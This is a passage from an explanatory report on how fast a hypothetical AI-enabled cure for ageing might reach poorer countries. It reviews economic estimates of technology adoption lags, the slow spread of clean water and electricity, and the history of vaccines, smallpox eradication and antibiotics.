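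Amodei had better news about philanthropy, one of the conditions of his forecast. He credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against HIV abroad, with saving tens of millions of lives, and says that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. But he complains that many rich people in technology now see giving as fraudulent or useless.

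The sums so far are small compared with the effort he says is necessary. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million over four years in grants, technical support and free use of Anthropic's AI, with a major focus on global health. If all of it went to the 4.6 billion people without essential health services, it would come to about one cent per person per year.

In June, Amodei (2026) complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move far more slowly than AI. According to The Decoder, he also warned that drug regulators such as the FDA and its European counterpart could be overwhelmed. Overwhelmed regulators would delay a cure's first sale, before any launch lag began.

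Amodei's most recent forecast is about cures, not access to them, and a disease disappears only where people can get the cure. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in, he thinks, less than a decade. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), he said this in a video for investors before Anthropic's flotation. The article also notes that his 2024 timeline applied only once powerful AI had emerged.

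### Where the two sides part

Hardly anyone on either side thinks that a cure would reach everyone at once, or that past experience is enough to settle the question. The two sides disagree on four points.

1. Whether lags are shrinking. Kurzweil expected the gap between early and late adopters to fall to a couple of years. People who expect a long delay reply that a technology can arrive sooner than its predecessors did and still reach few people.
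2. Which past technology a cure would resemble. Optimists compare it to the mobile phone, which Amodei notes spread through sub-Saharan Africa without help from charities. Pessimists compare it to water and electricity, or to medicines that need a working clinic. The answer depends largely on whether the cure is a tablet, an injection or a procedure, and on whether people must repeat it.
3. Who would pay. De Grey expects governments to pay because treatment would save them money. The doubt is greatest for countries that spend little on old people now, where someone else might have to pay.
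4. Whether AI makes delivery easier as well as invention. Amodei thinks it would. The research group Rethink Priorities finds that this depends on what is holding a country back, and sees most promise in discovering drugs and diagnosing disease. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, told Devex that health workers in poorer countries may take up AI faster because fewer of them fear for their jobs. He also said that many of their clinics still have no internet connection or electricity.

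## Adoption lags across two centuries of technologies

Kurzweil predicted that the gap between early and late adopters would shrink to a couple of years, and for some technologies it has. Economists have estimated adoption lags for technologies as old as the spinning machines of the 1770s, and they agree that newer technologies reach countries sooner than older ones did. They also find that poor countries use most technologies much less than rich countries do, even long after the technologies arrive.

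### How economists date a technology's arrival

Records of when a technology first reached a country are patchy, so economists estimate the date from later figures on how much the country used it, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the number of its computers. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption.

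Their method relies on how growth in use slows down. When a technology is new to a country, each further version that firms take up adds a lot, so use grows fast. Later versions add less, and growth settles to a steady rate. In simplified form the curve is:

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of use in year $t$, adjusted for the country's income. The year of invention is $\tau$ and the adoption lag is $D$, so $t - \tau - D$ is the number of years since the technology arrived. The height of the curve, $a$, reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. Use grows each year by $b + c/(t - \tau - D)$. If $c$ were 1, the second term would add about 20 percentage points to annual growth five years after arrival, but only 2 points after fifty years. The more sharply a country's curve is still bending, therefore, the more recently the technology probably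 arrived.

The draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008) uses steam and motor ships as an example and measures adoption lags from the first American steamboat patent in 1788. Its curves imply that the ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. These dates are not literal. Japanese companies ran steamships in the 1870s, but the curve fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet. Steamers also called at Nigerian ports in the nineteenth century, but the data cover each country's own fleet. An estimated lag is best read as the time until a country started using a technology itself.

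In the same draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so adoption began speeding up long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend cannot go on for ever. The lag was about six years for the internet, which dates from 1983, and at that rate it would reach zero for anything invented after about 1997.

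A country's adoption lags can also shrink. Japan was as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships, but after its government began to modernise the country in the late 1860s, it caught up with other industrial countries on the technologies of that century. It adopted oxygen steelmaking, invented in 1950, five years ahead of the average rich country. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but newer ones sooner than Latin America did. These changes took decades and came with very fast economic growth, so they give little reason to expect quick access in a country that is still poor when a cure is invented.

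### Earlier arrival but a wider gap in use

Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* The average adoption lag was 42 years. Lags fell faster in the rest of the world than in 17 rich countries they call Western, including Japan, so the gap in arrival dates narrowed.

The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, was wider for newer technologies. In the average country, intensity was 47 per cent of the Western level. For each year later that a technology was invented, its relative intensity in non-Western countries was about 0.5 per cent lower, which adds up to a drop of about 40 per cent over a century of inventions.

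An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), reports that steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, while computers reached Vietnam 11 years after the United States. But the gap in long-run use, relative to the size of each economy, was larger for computers. Britain used the ships about two and a half times as much as Indonesia, and the United States used computers about five times as much as Vietnam.

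Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in how technology spread account for about three-quarters of the widening income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. In the twentieth century, the main cause was differences in how intensively countries used technologies, rather than late arrival.

An older paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), covered about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 per cent a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. This and the previous result can both be true if the gap narrows as each technology gets older but starts wider, or settles at a wider level, for newer ones. The paper also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so those that waited longest for earlier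 technologies would probably wait longest for a cure.

### The 2026 estimates

The most recent estimates come from Fink and colleagues, who added mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric cars to the earlier data. They cover 31 technologies in 139 countries and find an average lag of 41 years. The table shows seven of the technologies. Its last column converts the paper's estimates of intensity from logarithms to percentages.

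| Technology | Invented | Countries with usable estimates | Average lag (years) | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 46 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 24 | 14 | 76 |
| Liver transplants | 1963 | 19 | 19 | 60 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 16 | 13 | 59 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 43 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 32 | 2 | 135 |

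Mobile phones and the internet, the usual examples of fast diffusion, arrived decades faster than electricity did. But the average country's use of them falls short of the level in advanced countries by about as much as its use of electricity does. So a technology's early arrival is a poor guide to how many people will benefit from it.

Fink and colleagues estimate that, across all technologies, developing economies use them 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. That average seems to include the advanced economies, which raises it. In another calculation that separates the two groups, they get 44 per cent.

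4G is the main exception, at 135 per cent. Many developing countries never built much of a fixed telephone network and went straight to mobile phones. But the 4G data count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. The method also adjusts for income, so a poor country whose network reaches most of its people can score higher than a rich one whose network reaches nearly everyone. The equivalent for a cure would be to count the people who live near a clinic that stocks it.

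4G also had an easier start than the first mobile phones, because operators could often install the equipment on their existing masts and sell the service to existing subscribers. A tablet for ageing sold through existing pharmacies would have the same advantage, but a treatment that needed new specialist centres would not.

The type of technology on its own explains 58 per cent of the variation in adoption lags, while the country explains 28 per cent. The two overlap, and together they explain 72 per cent. Knowing whether a cure for ageing is a pill or an operation would therefore help a forecaster more than knowing the country.

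Some recent technologies have spread slowly. By Fink and colleagues' count, solar power took 56 years to reach the average country after Bell Labs made the silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars took 37 years after General Motors built a prototype in 1973. Both were too expensive for most buyers until long after those dates. A cure for ageing could spread slowly for the same reason if it were first sold at the price of a gene therapy.

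They also find that lags have fallen much faster for technologies invented since 1990, and that developing countries have started to catch up in how intensively they use technologies. Both results depend on three generations of mobile networks (2G, 3G and 4G) and fewer than 100 estimates. The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but the data include only two of these, with estimated lags of 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G.

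### Weaknesses in the estimates

Fink and colleagues could use only 1,275 of the 2,233 estimates (57 per cent). They discarded the rest because they were too imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. They kept 49 of 139 countries for the telephone and only 23 of 110 for 2G.

Comin and Hobijn dropped about a third of their estimates, and they give three reasons why some were implausible. Some data are too noisy to show a curve. Some series start long after the technology arrived, when the curve is already nearly straight. In some African countries, decolonisation or civil war bent the curve the wrong way. Late-starting data probably remove early adopters from the sample, while wars probably remove late ones, so it is hard to tell whether the average lag is too long or too short.

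The choice of technologies is a clearer source of bias. Comin and Mestieri, like Fink and colleagues, picked major technologies that rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This leaves out technologies that never caught on in poor countries, so the averages are probably too optimistic for a new technology whose success is unknown.

The estimates for the three medical technologies, all hospital procedures, are the weakest. They cover 16 to 24 countries, most of them probably rich, since the 17 advanced economies have data on an average of 29.5 of the 31 technologies and the 36 African countries on 12.4. Fink and colleagues have no estimate for a tablet or a vaccine, which might spread much faster.

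Finally, all of these lags measure arrival and not coverage.

### From invention to average use

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tries to estimate the longer delay, from invention until the average person in the world benefits. He first drafted the report in 2023 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, to judge whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics. The delay matters because a new pathogen could cross the world in weeks, while the benefits of science spread over decades.

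Clancy compares the world average with the leading scientific countries in two ways. For income, he calculates how long the world would take to reach their current level at its usual growth of 2.2 per cent a year. In 2019 it would have taken 62 years to reach the United States' level, and he uses 60 years as a typical figure. For health, he finds the year when each leading country's life expectancy matched today's world average.

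| Year | World life expectancy | Years behind the US | Years behind Germany | Years behind the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 56.1 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 1980 | 60.6 | 49 | – | 47 |
| 1990 | 64.0 | 48 | – | 47 |
| 2000 | 66.5 | 53 | 50 | 53 |
| 2010 | 70.1 | 46 | 47 | 56 |
| 2019 | 72.8 | 43 | 40 | 44 |

In 2019, for instance, world life expectancy matched that of the United States in 1976. Clancy takes 48 years as the lag for health and averages it with the lag for income to get 54 years. He adds 20 years for turning science into inventions, for a total of 74. The lag in health appears from the table to have been shrinking, but he chose not to assume that this would continue.

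His rough estimate of 54 years covers new technology in general and probably overstates the delay for a single medicine. In 1970 world life expectancy matched that of the United States in 1920, yet many poor countries were by then using antibiotics, which nobody had in 1920. People there still died young because of poverty, dirty water and a shortage of doctors. Those problems would also shorten lives after a cure for ageing, but they would not necessarily keep the cure from reaching poor countries.

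### Whether life expectancy is converging

The lag has stopped shrinking since the pandemic. World life expectancy fell to 71.5 years in 2021, according to Naharnet's *Life expectancy almost back to pre-Covid levels, says WHO* (2026). By 2023 it had recovered to 73.3, just below the 73.4 of 2019, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Since world life expectancy did not rise over those four years, its lag behind the United States, which reached a similar level in the 1970s, must have grown by about four years on Clancy's method. Healthy life expectancy, the number of years people live in good health, was still 0.4 years below its 2019 level.

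Life expectancy still differs widely between regions. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for population studies, puts it at 64.4 years in Africa, 75.4 in Asia and 79.6 in Europe in 2026. Infant deaths, which a cure for ageing would not prevent, explain part of the gap of about 15 years between Africa and Europe.

Life expectancy has converged somewhat across countries over the longer run. GlobeChart's *Life Expectancy Gaps*, an unsigned compilation of data, puts the gap between the longest-lived and shortest-lived countries at 41 years in 1990 and its narrowing since then at 8 years. One war or epidemic in a small country can shift this gap. If the pace since 1990 is representative, closing the remaining 33 years would take well over a century.

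Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) describes a December report from the UN Development Programme on its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The index rose by 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its usual yearly gain between 1999 and 2019, and the poorest countries are falling furthest behind. If this continued, the countries least able to deliver a cure for ageing would not be getting much better at doing so when it arrived.

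### What a forecaster can infer for a new treatment

In the data of Fink and colleagues, every technology dating from 1950 or later, except solar power, wind power and electric cars, reached the average country in 2 to 19 years. That range is a reasonable first guess for how long a new treatment would take. The three hospital procedures took 13 to 19 years.

For a medicine, these lags would include the years of trials. If trials took ten years and the treatment reached the average country 14 years after its invention, the average launch lag would be only four years. Most of the delay might then come before anyone could buy the treatment.

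After a treatment arrives in a country, it takes more time to reach wide coverage, and these studies provide much less evidence about that stage. If a treatment arrived 14 years after invention and took another 10 to reach half of the people who needed it, the total lag would be 24 years. If it spread as slowly as Clancy's average, the total would be closer to 54.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what holds the treatment back. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) lists four factors that determine how fast a technology spreads: its traits, the flow of information, a country's capacity to absorb it, and policy, including patents. Information would hardly matter for a cure for ageing, but the other three could all delay its spread. A country's capacity would matter most if the treatment needed trained staff or regular monitoring.

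The range of 2 to 19 years is least reliable for the poorest countries, which are the most likely to be missing from the data and have usually been among the last to adopt earlier technologies. In a country like Chad or Malawi, the lag would probably be near the top of the range or longer, unless others pay for the treatment and help deliver it.

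## How clean water and electricity spread

Electricity took an average of 49 years after its invention to reach a country, and in many countries most people then waited decades more to get it. Clean water has spread even more slowly. Much of the delay came from the cost of pipes and wires, which a cure for ageing would not need.

### Clean water in rich cities

Engineers could clean a city's water long before most cities did. In 1829 the Chelsea Waterworks in London began filtering river water through sand. Hamburg, one of the richest cities in Europe, still pumped unfiltered water from the Elbe in 1892, when cholera killed more than 8,000 people there. The neighbouring town of Altona took its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewage, but filtered it and had far fewer deaths for its size.

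The delay in American cities was largely due to a lack of money. Philadelphia completed the country's first large municipal waterworks in 1801, but many cities had none until about 1900. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller argued in 2006 that the building boom came once bond markets had grown enough for cities to borrow the money.

Chlorine arrived later and spread much faster. In September 1908 Jersey City, New Jersey, became the first American city to chlorinate its water continuously, and within about ten years more than a thousand North American towns and cities had done the same. They could move quickly because a waterworks that already piped water to its customers needed only dosing equipment. Chlorination did not help people whose homes had no pipes. In 1940 about 45 per cent of American homes still lacked complete plumbing, meaning hot and cold running water, a bath or shower,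 and a flush toilet.

Economists disagree about how many lives water treatment saved. Cutler and Miller, in a 2005 study of 13 American cities, compared death rates before and after each city began treating its water. They attributed nearly half of the fall in overall mortality between 1900 and 1936, and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality, to filtration and chlorination. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees redid the analysis in 2022 with 25 cities, correcting errors in the earlier data. They found that filtration cut infant deaths by roughly a tenth, and that neither treatment contributed much to the fall in overall mortality. If they are right, the slow spread of water treatment caused far fewer deaths in American cities than the 2005 study suggested. The benefit may be larger in poor countries today. Michael Kremer and colleagues pooled randomised trials there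 and estimated that treating water cuts deaths among children under five by about a quarter.

### Who has clean water now

World figures usually come from the WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025), which sorts households into five levels of access. An "improved" source means piped water, a borehole, a protected well or spring, rainwater, or water bought in bottles or from a tanker.

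| Level | What it requires | People in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safely managed | Improved source at home, available when needed, free of faecal and priority chemical contamination | 6 billion |
| Basic | Improved source within a 30-minute round trip, including queuing | 1.4 billion |
| Limited | Improved source, but a longer trip | 287 million |
| Unimproved | Unprotected well or spring | 302 million |
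| Surface water | River, lake, pond or canal | 106 million |

In 2024, 91 per cent of people had at least basic water and 696 million did not. A family that walks ten minutes to a protected well has basic water, even if the well contains bacteria. By a stricter standard, 74 per cent of people had clean water and 2.1 billion did not, about three times as many as lacked basic water. The data for the stricter standard cover only 72 per cent of the world's population and include no national figure for China.

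The next table shows coverage by place and income. The programme calculates how many percentage points a year each income group must gain to reach 99 per cent by 2030. The figures in the last four rows are approximate because they are 99 minus six years of those gains.

| Group | Safely managed (%) | At least basic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 74 | 91 |
| Urban | 83 | 96 |
| Rural | 60 | 85 |
| High-income countries | about 96 | over 99 |
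| Upper-middle-income | about 78 | about 96 |
| Lower-middle-income | about 69 | about 91 |
| Low-income | about 31 | about 62 |

Rural coverage of safely managed water rose from 42 per cent in 2000 to 60 per cent in 2024. Another 1.5 billion city dwellers gained the service over the same period, but cities grew just as fast, so urban coverage was 83 per cent in both years. In low-income countries the number of people without safely managed water rose from roughly 450 million in 2015 to 520 million in 2024. Basic water coverage in those countries has risen by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would take another 46 years to reach everyone.

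National averages hide wide gaps. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a 2018 survey found basic water coverage of 97 per cent in the capital, Kinshasa, and 2 per cent in Mongala province. Rich countries have gaps too. The programme cites an estimate that 1.4 million people in the United States lacked complete plumbing in 2014, and that Native American households were 19 times as likely as white ones to lack it.

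Yet even pipes can spread quickly when a government pays for them. In 2019 India began a campaign to bring tap water to every rural home. By the government's own count, the share of rural households with a tap rose from about 17 per cent to about 80 per cent in six years, an increase of well over 100 million homes. Some of those taps may run for only an hour or two a day. The largest gains in access to basic water since 2015 were in Somalia, from 54 to 75 per cent, and Afghanistan, from 61 to 81 per cent. Surveys in war zones may be unreliable, but these figures suggest that the simplest services can spread without a strong state, although having one helps.

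### From Pearl Street to the farm

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying about 400 lamps in lower Manhattan in September 1882. By 1930 about 85 per cent of non-farm homes in the United States had electricity, but only about 10 per cent of farms did. Private power companies saw little profit in building long lines to a few scattered customers.

In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans, mostly to co-operatives that farmers formed to build and run their own lines. Its engineers also simplified the design of rural lines and roughly halved the cost of each mile. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940, 78 per cent by 1950 and more than 90 per cent by the mid-1950s. The technology had hardly changed since 1930, but the government was now willing to lend for rural lines, and on easier terms.

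China connected some 900 million people to electricity in the decades after 1949 and reached its last villages in 2015. India started later but connected people faster. SEforALL, which campaigns for universal energy access, estimates in *Tracking SDG7* (2026) that about 293 million Indians have been connected since 2010. From 2017 the Indian government offered free connections to poor households, and counted some 26 million newly connected homes within about 18 months.

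Other countries have also moved fast once they began. The 2010 figures below come from subtracting 14 years of each country's average yearly gain from its 2024 coverage.

| Place and period | Coverage at start (%) | Coverage at end (%) | Gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US farms, 1935–1950 | about 12 | about 78 | 4.4 |
| Cambodia, 2010–2024 | 31 | 99 | 4.9 |
| Rwanda, 2010–2024 | 10 | 72 | 4.4 |
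| Kenya, 2010–2024 | 19 | 77 | 4.1 |
| Malawi, 2010–2024 | 9 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Chad, 2010–2024 | 6 | 13 | 0.5 |

A determined campaign seems to raise electricity coverage by four or five percentage points a year, both in 1940s America and in present-day Rwanda. At that pace, a country goes from no coverage to half its people in 11 or 12 years. Most of the delay between the opening of the Pearl Street power station and electricity reaching a Cambodian village therefore came before the campaign started. Malawi and Chad have yet to start a campaign that works.

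### Electricity today

The data for the last five rows, and the main figures for the world, come from *Tracking SDG 7* (2026), published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), UNSD, the World Bank and WHO. It found that 92 per cent of people had electricity in 2024 and 655 million did not. Of those without it, 563 million lived in sub-Saharan Africa, almost exactly as many as in 2010. The number of rural people without power in Central and Southern Asia fell from 383 million to 16 million between 2010 and 2024.

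Progress has slowed. The number of people without electricity fell by only about 11 million between 2023 and 2024. The IEA's separate count is higher, at 730 million people without power in 2024, according to Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. Part of the difference is probably that household surveys pick up solar kits and informal connections that official records miss.

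As with water, the number of people counted as having electricity depends on how access is defined. SEforALL gives the minimum as 3 watts for four hours a day, enough to run a small light and charge a phone. That is about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year for a household. One proposed target, the Modern Energy Minimum, is 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for each person, with 300 used at home and 700 outside it. By that standard, electricity would appear to have spread even more slowly.

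### Why both were slow

Most of a network's cost is fixed equipment, so the cost per home depends on how many homes share it. If a kilometre of power line costs $15,000, that is $300 a home when 50 homes share it and $5,000 a home when three do. Water pipes work the same way, with the added cost of digging trenches. This is why both services reached cities first, and why 447 million people in rural sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity.

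Even where a power line runs past the house, the household has to pay to connect and to wire its rooms. In Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda, only 31 to 38 per cent of households in places with a grid were connected to it when surveyed. In an experiment published in 2020, the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered rural Kenyan households a connection at different prices, chosen at random by village. Almost everyone accepted a free connection, about a quarter accepted at $171, and hardly anyone paid the full price of $398. The monthly bill is also a barrier. The five agencies estimate that only 22 per cent of households without electricity earn enough to pay for even a basic service.

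Unpaid bills weaken the company that runs the network. In 2020, the economist Robin Burgess and colleagues described how this happens in parts of India. Many customers leave bills unpaid or tap the lines illegally, and politicians tolerate it, so the utility loses money on every unit it supplies. It limits its losses by cutting the power for part of the day, which gives customers less reason to pay. A utility in this position can't borrow to extend its lines.

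Water systems also break down. A review by Tim Foster and colleagues found that about one in four handpumps in sub-Saharan Africa was out of order at any given time. Donors like to pay for new pumps but leave repairs to villages that may have neither the parts nor a mechanic.

Population growth then cancels much of the progress. Between 2022 and 2024 about 42 million people a year gained electricity in sub-Saharan Africa, while the population grew by 38 million a year. At those rates it would take about 130 years to reach everyone, compared with 13 years if the population stayed the same size. Nearly 250 million more urban Africans had electricity in 2024 than in 2010, but the number without it fell only from 98 million to 95 million.

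War and displacement make it harder to spread clean water and electricity. Twelve of the 20 countries with the most people lacking electricity are affected by conflict or have very weak governments.

### What universal access would cost

Connecting everyone to electricity by 2030 would cost $45 billion a year, according to the IEA estimate in *The Outlook for SDG 7*, a chapter of the five agencies' Tracking SDG7 report. That would cover power stations, networks and stand-alone systems for 110 million new people a year, or about $410 each. SEforALL estimates about $30 billion a year for 177 million people a year, or $170 each, so it must assume cheaper connections. Either sum is less than 0.05 per cent of the world's annual output.

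Actual spending is hard to compare with this. International public finance for clean energy in developing countries was $24.6 billion in 2024 (World Bank 2026). The least developed countries received $3.7 billion of it, 11 per cent less than the year before. Much of the total pays for projects such as large hydropower and wind, which may connect nobody new, but it leaves out what poor countries and private companies spend themselves.

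The shortfall is clearer for solar kits, which are the cheapest way for 398 million people to get electricity. Supplying them all by 2030 would cost $21 billion, only about $53 each, or $3.5 billion a year. Investors put in $300 million in 2024, less than a tenth of the yearly amount needed.

Through Mission 300, the World Bank Group and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030, and they have pledged $53 billion between them. According to SEforALL, the programme has reached over 50 million people since July 2023, at nearly double the earlier rate, but would have to triple its pace to meet the target.

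Clean water would cost more. *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, a plan for large-scale giving by Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues, estimates that providing clean water and sanitation for everyone "once and for all" would cost $1.22 trillion. "Once and for all" is optimistic, because pumps and treatment works need money every year. In 2016, a World Bank study by Guy Hutton and Mili Varughese estimated that meeting the stricter international targets for water, sanitation and hygiene would take $114 billion a year in construction alone until 2030, about three times what was being spent.

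Treating five billion people at $100 each a year would cost about eleven times the IEA's yearly figure for electricity, and if the treatment were lifelong, that cost would continue indefinitely. Many of the five billion live in countries that could pay for treatment themselves, as they did for power lines, but the countries still without electricity have been waiting for much smaller sums.

### How far a medicine resembles a network

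A person who uses 50 litres of water a day needs about 18 tonnes of it a year. A year's supply of daily half-gram tablets weighs about 180 grams, a hundred thousand times less. Water in such quantities has to come through a pipe, but a motorcycle could carry a year's tablets for a whole village. The obstacle that did most to slow these networks therefore would not apply to a medicine in tablet form, though several of the others would.

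| Obstacle | Water or electricity network | One-off injection | Daily tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment to every home | Pipe or wire | None | None |
| Reaching remote people | Very expensive | One visit | Repeated deliveries |
| Trained staff | Engineers for the system | A nurse or doctor for each patient | Few, unless patients need monitoring |
| Payment | Every month | Once | For life |
| Upkeep | Pumps, pipes and lines | Little | An unbroken supply |
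| Patents | Expired long ago | Likely at first | Likely at first |

A new drug would face a barrier that water filtration did not, because it would be patented. Nobody owned the idea of filtering water in 1950, so a poor country that could raise the money was free to build treatment plants. The same country would have to buy a new drug from the patent holder or wait for the patent to expire.

Population growth would matter less for a cure than it did for water and electricity networks. A baby needs clean water at once but would not need treatment for ageing until adulthood, so children born after the launch would not add to the number of people needing treatment for about 25 years. But more of Africa's large generation of existing children would reach that age every year.

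Distance would still affect access to a cure, because clinics' supplies travel by road. In Laos, coverage of basic water rose by 25 percentage points between 2006 and 2023 both in villages near an all-season road and in villages far from one, so the gap between them stayed at about 20 points. Income would matter too. In Zambia in 2018, 94 per cent of the richest fifth of households had electricity, against 7 per cent of the poorest fifth. In Cambodia, which had connected nearly everyone, the figures were 99 and 93 per cent. The poor may catch up only near the end of a campaign, even where the government intends to reach them.

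### Technologies that avoided the network

Mobile phones needed no wire to each home. One mast serves thousands of people, and customers pay in advance in small amounts, so the operator has no unpaid bills. Companies selling solar kits copied the method, letting customers pay in instalments by phone and switching the kit off if they stop paying. A drug company could also sell a lifelong treatment in small prepaid amounts, but a customer who missed payments would start ageing again.

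It is unclear how many people solar kits have reached. The World Bank estimates that they served 449 million people in 2024, of whom about 65 per cent, or 290 million, had no grid connection. IRENA counts only 31 million people living off the grid with solar home systems of verified quality. The estimates differ so much partly because the World Bank scales up from the sales of companies that it thinks make up 29 per cent of the market. The kits also supply far less power than a grid connection, and about 290 million of the 449 million people get only the lowest level of service. Energize reports that grid extensions and mini-grids (small local networks) made up almost 90 per cent of new connections in the latest year of IEA data.

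Some people without good tap water have also turned to bottled water. In Thailand the share of people who drink mainly packaged water rose from 5 per cent in 1990 to more than 80 per cent in 2023, without any campaign. But worldwide, six times as many people have gained piped water since 2015 as have gained water from other improved sources.

Home chlorine treatment is a better comparison for a medicine, because it needs neither a pipe nor a doctor. A family can treat its drinking water for a few dollars a year. Kremer and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of households in rural Kenya used chlorine when they had to buy it in shops. When the researchers put free dispensers beside the wells and paid a local person to promote them, more than half did. So a cheap, life-saving product can fail to reach people even when it needs no network, and small changes in price and convenience can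 greatly increase its use.

People would probably want a cure for ageing more than they want chlorine, which tastes unpleasant and mainly protects small children from invisible germs. An old person who felt younger after a few months of treatment would need little persuading to continue. A drug that only slowed ageing would be more like chlorine, since a healthy 40-year-old might take it for years without noticing any difference.

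## Vaccines, antibiotics and other short treatments

If a cure for ageing were an injection or a short course of tablets, health workers would need to reach each person only once or a few times. Vaccinators have been trying to do this since about 1800, and since the 1940s doctors have had drugs that cure infections in days or months. Some of these treatments spread across the world in a few years, but others still do not reach most of the people who need them, even though they cost very little and work very well.

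### Smallpox

Smallpox killed up to 30 per cent of the people who caught it. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected people against smallpox, and he published the method in 1798. The vaccine reached Spain in December 1800. By 1804 doctors had it in the Americas, India and Australia, according to *The World's First Immunization Campaign* (Mark and Rigau-Pérez, 2009).

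Cowpox vaccine dried on threads or sealed between glass plates often spoiled on long, hot voyages. King Carlos IV of Spain therefore paid for an expedition under the military surgeon Francisco Xavier de Balmis, which left Corunna in November 1803 with 22 orphaned boys aged three to nine. To keep the vaccine alive, the staff passed the cowpox from one boy's arm to the next until the ship reached the Caribbean.

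Balmis found that the vaccine had reached Puerto Rico, Cuba and Mexico before him, because local doctors had sent for it. In Mexico, though, nobody was distributing it systematically. His team vaccinated people for free, trained doctors and set up boards to maintain the supply. It reached at least 100,000 people there, perhaps a fifth of those who could have benefited. A second party under José Salvany crossed the Andes, and Salvany reported nearly 200,000 vaccinations in Peru before dying on the journey in 1810.

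Many of these gains did not last. Macao's first supply died out within months, and in 1810 Spain sent Balmis back to Mexico to restore the vaccine where it had disappeared. The authorities had expected local doctors to keep the chain of vaccinations going without extra money, and then the wars of independence broke up many of the boards. On St Helena, Balmis found an unopened consignment of vaccine that Jenner had sent years earlier.

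Smallpox was still spreading in about 30 countries in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it. By then vaccinators had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, and a simple forked needle. Seventeen of 21 countries in western and central Africa, a region with some of the world's poorest countries, were free of smallpox within two years. The whole campaign cost about $23 million a year, according to a case study by the Center for Global Development, and the countries that still had the disease paid two-thirds of it. The campaign was always short of money. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, puts WHO's own regular spending on it at no more than about $2.4 million in most years.

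The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. WHO gave 55,000 vaccinations in response to his case, according to the history magazine Origins. The vaccine had crossed the oceans in less than ten years, but eradicating the disease took about 170 more years.

Amodei cites smallpox as an example of what a top-down campaign can do in poor countries. The example is weaker for ageing, because vaccinators could stop a smallpox outbreak without reaching everybody, by finding each new case and vaccinating the people around it. Ageing does not pass from person to person, so a cure would have to reach every patient.

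### Penicillin, streptomycin and DDT

Before about 1940, poor countries had few effective drugs against the infections that killed most of their people. Controlling disease mainly meant expensive public works, such as draining swamps, and colonial governments were reluctant to pay for them. Then three cheap products arrived within a few years. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, but it was not used on a large scale until 1943, by Allied armies in North Africa. Streptomycin, the first drug to cure tuberculosis, followed in 1944. Chemists had first made DDT in 1874, but its power to kill insects was not discovered until 1939. DDT sprayed on a wall remained lethal to mosquitoes landing there for up to six months.

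Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) report in *Disease and Development* that most of these products were available in almost every country by 1950. That is a launch lag of less than ten years, at a time when many countries had hardly any clinics. Besides the products themselves, Acemoglu and Johnson credit the founding of WHO, which worked with UNICEF to take treatments to poorer countries, and a growing belief that medical advances should be shared.

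Their main question was whether better health makes countries richer. To answer it, they needed a measure of how much each country stood to gain from the new treatments, whatever its government did. They collected death rates from 15 infectious diseases in 47 countries and calculated what they call predicted mortality. In simplified form:

$$M_{it} = \sum_{d} (1 - I_{dt})\, m_{d,i}$$

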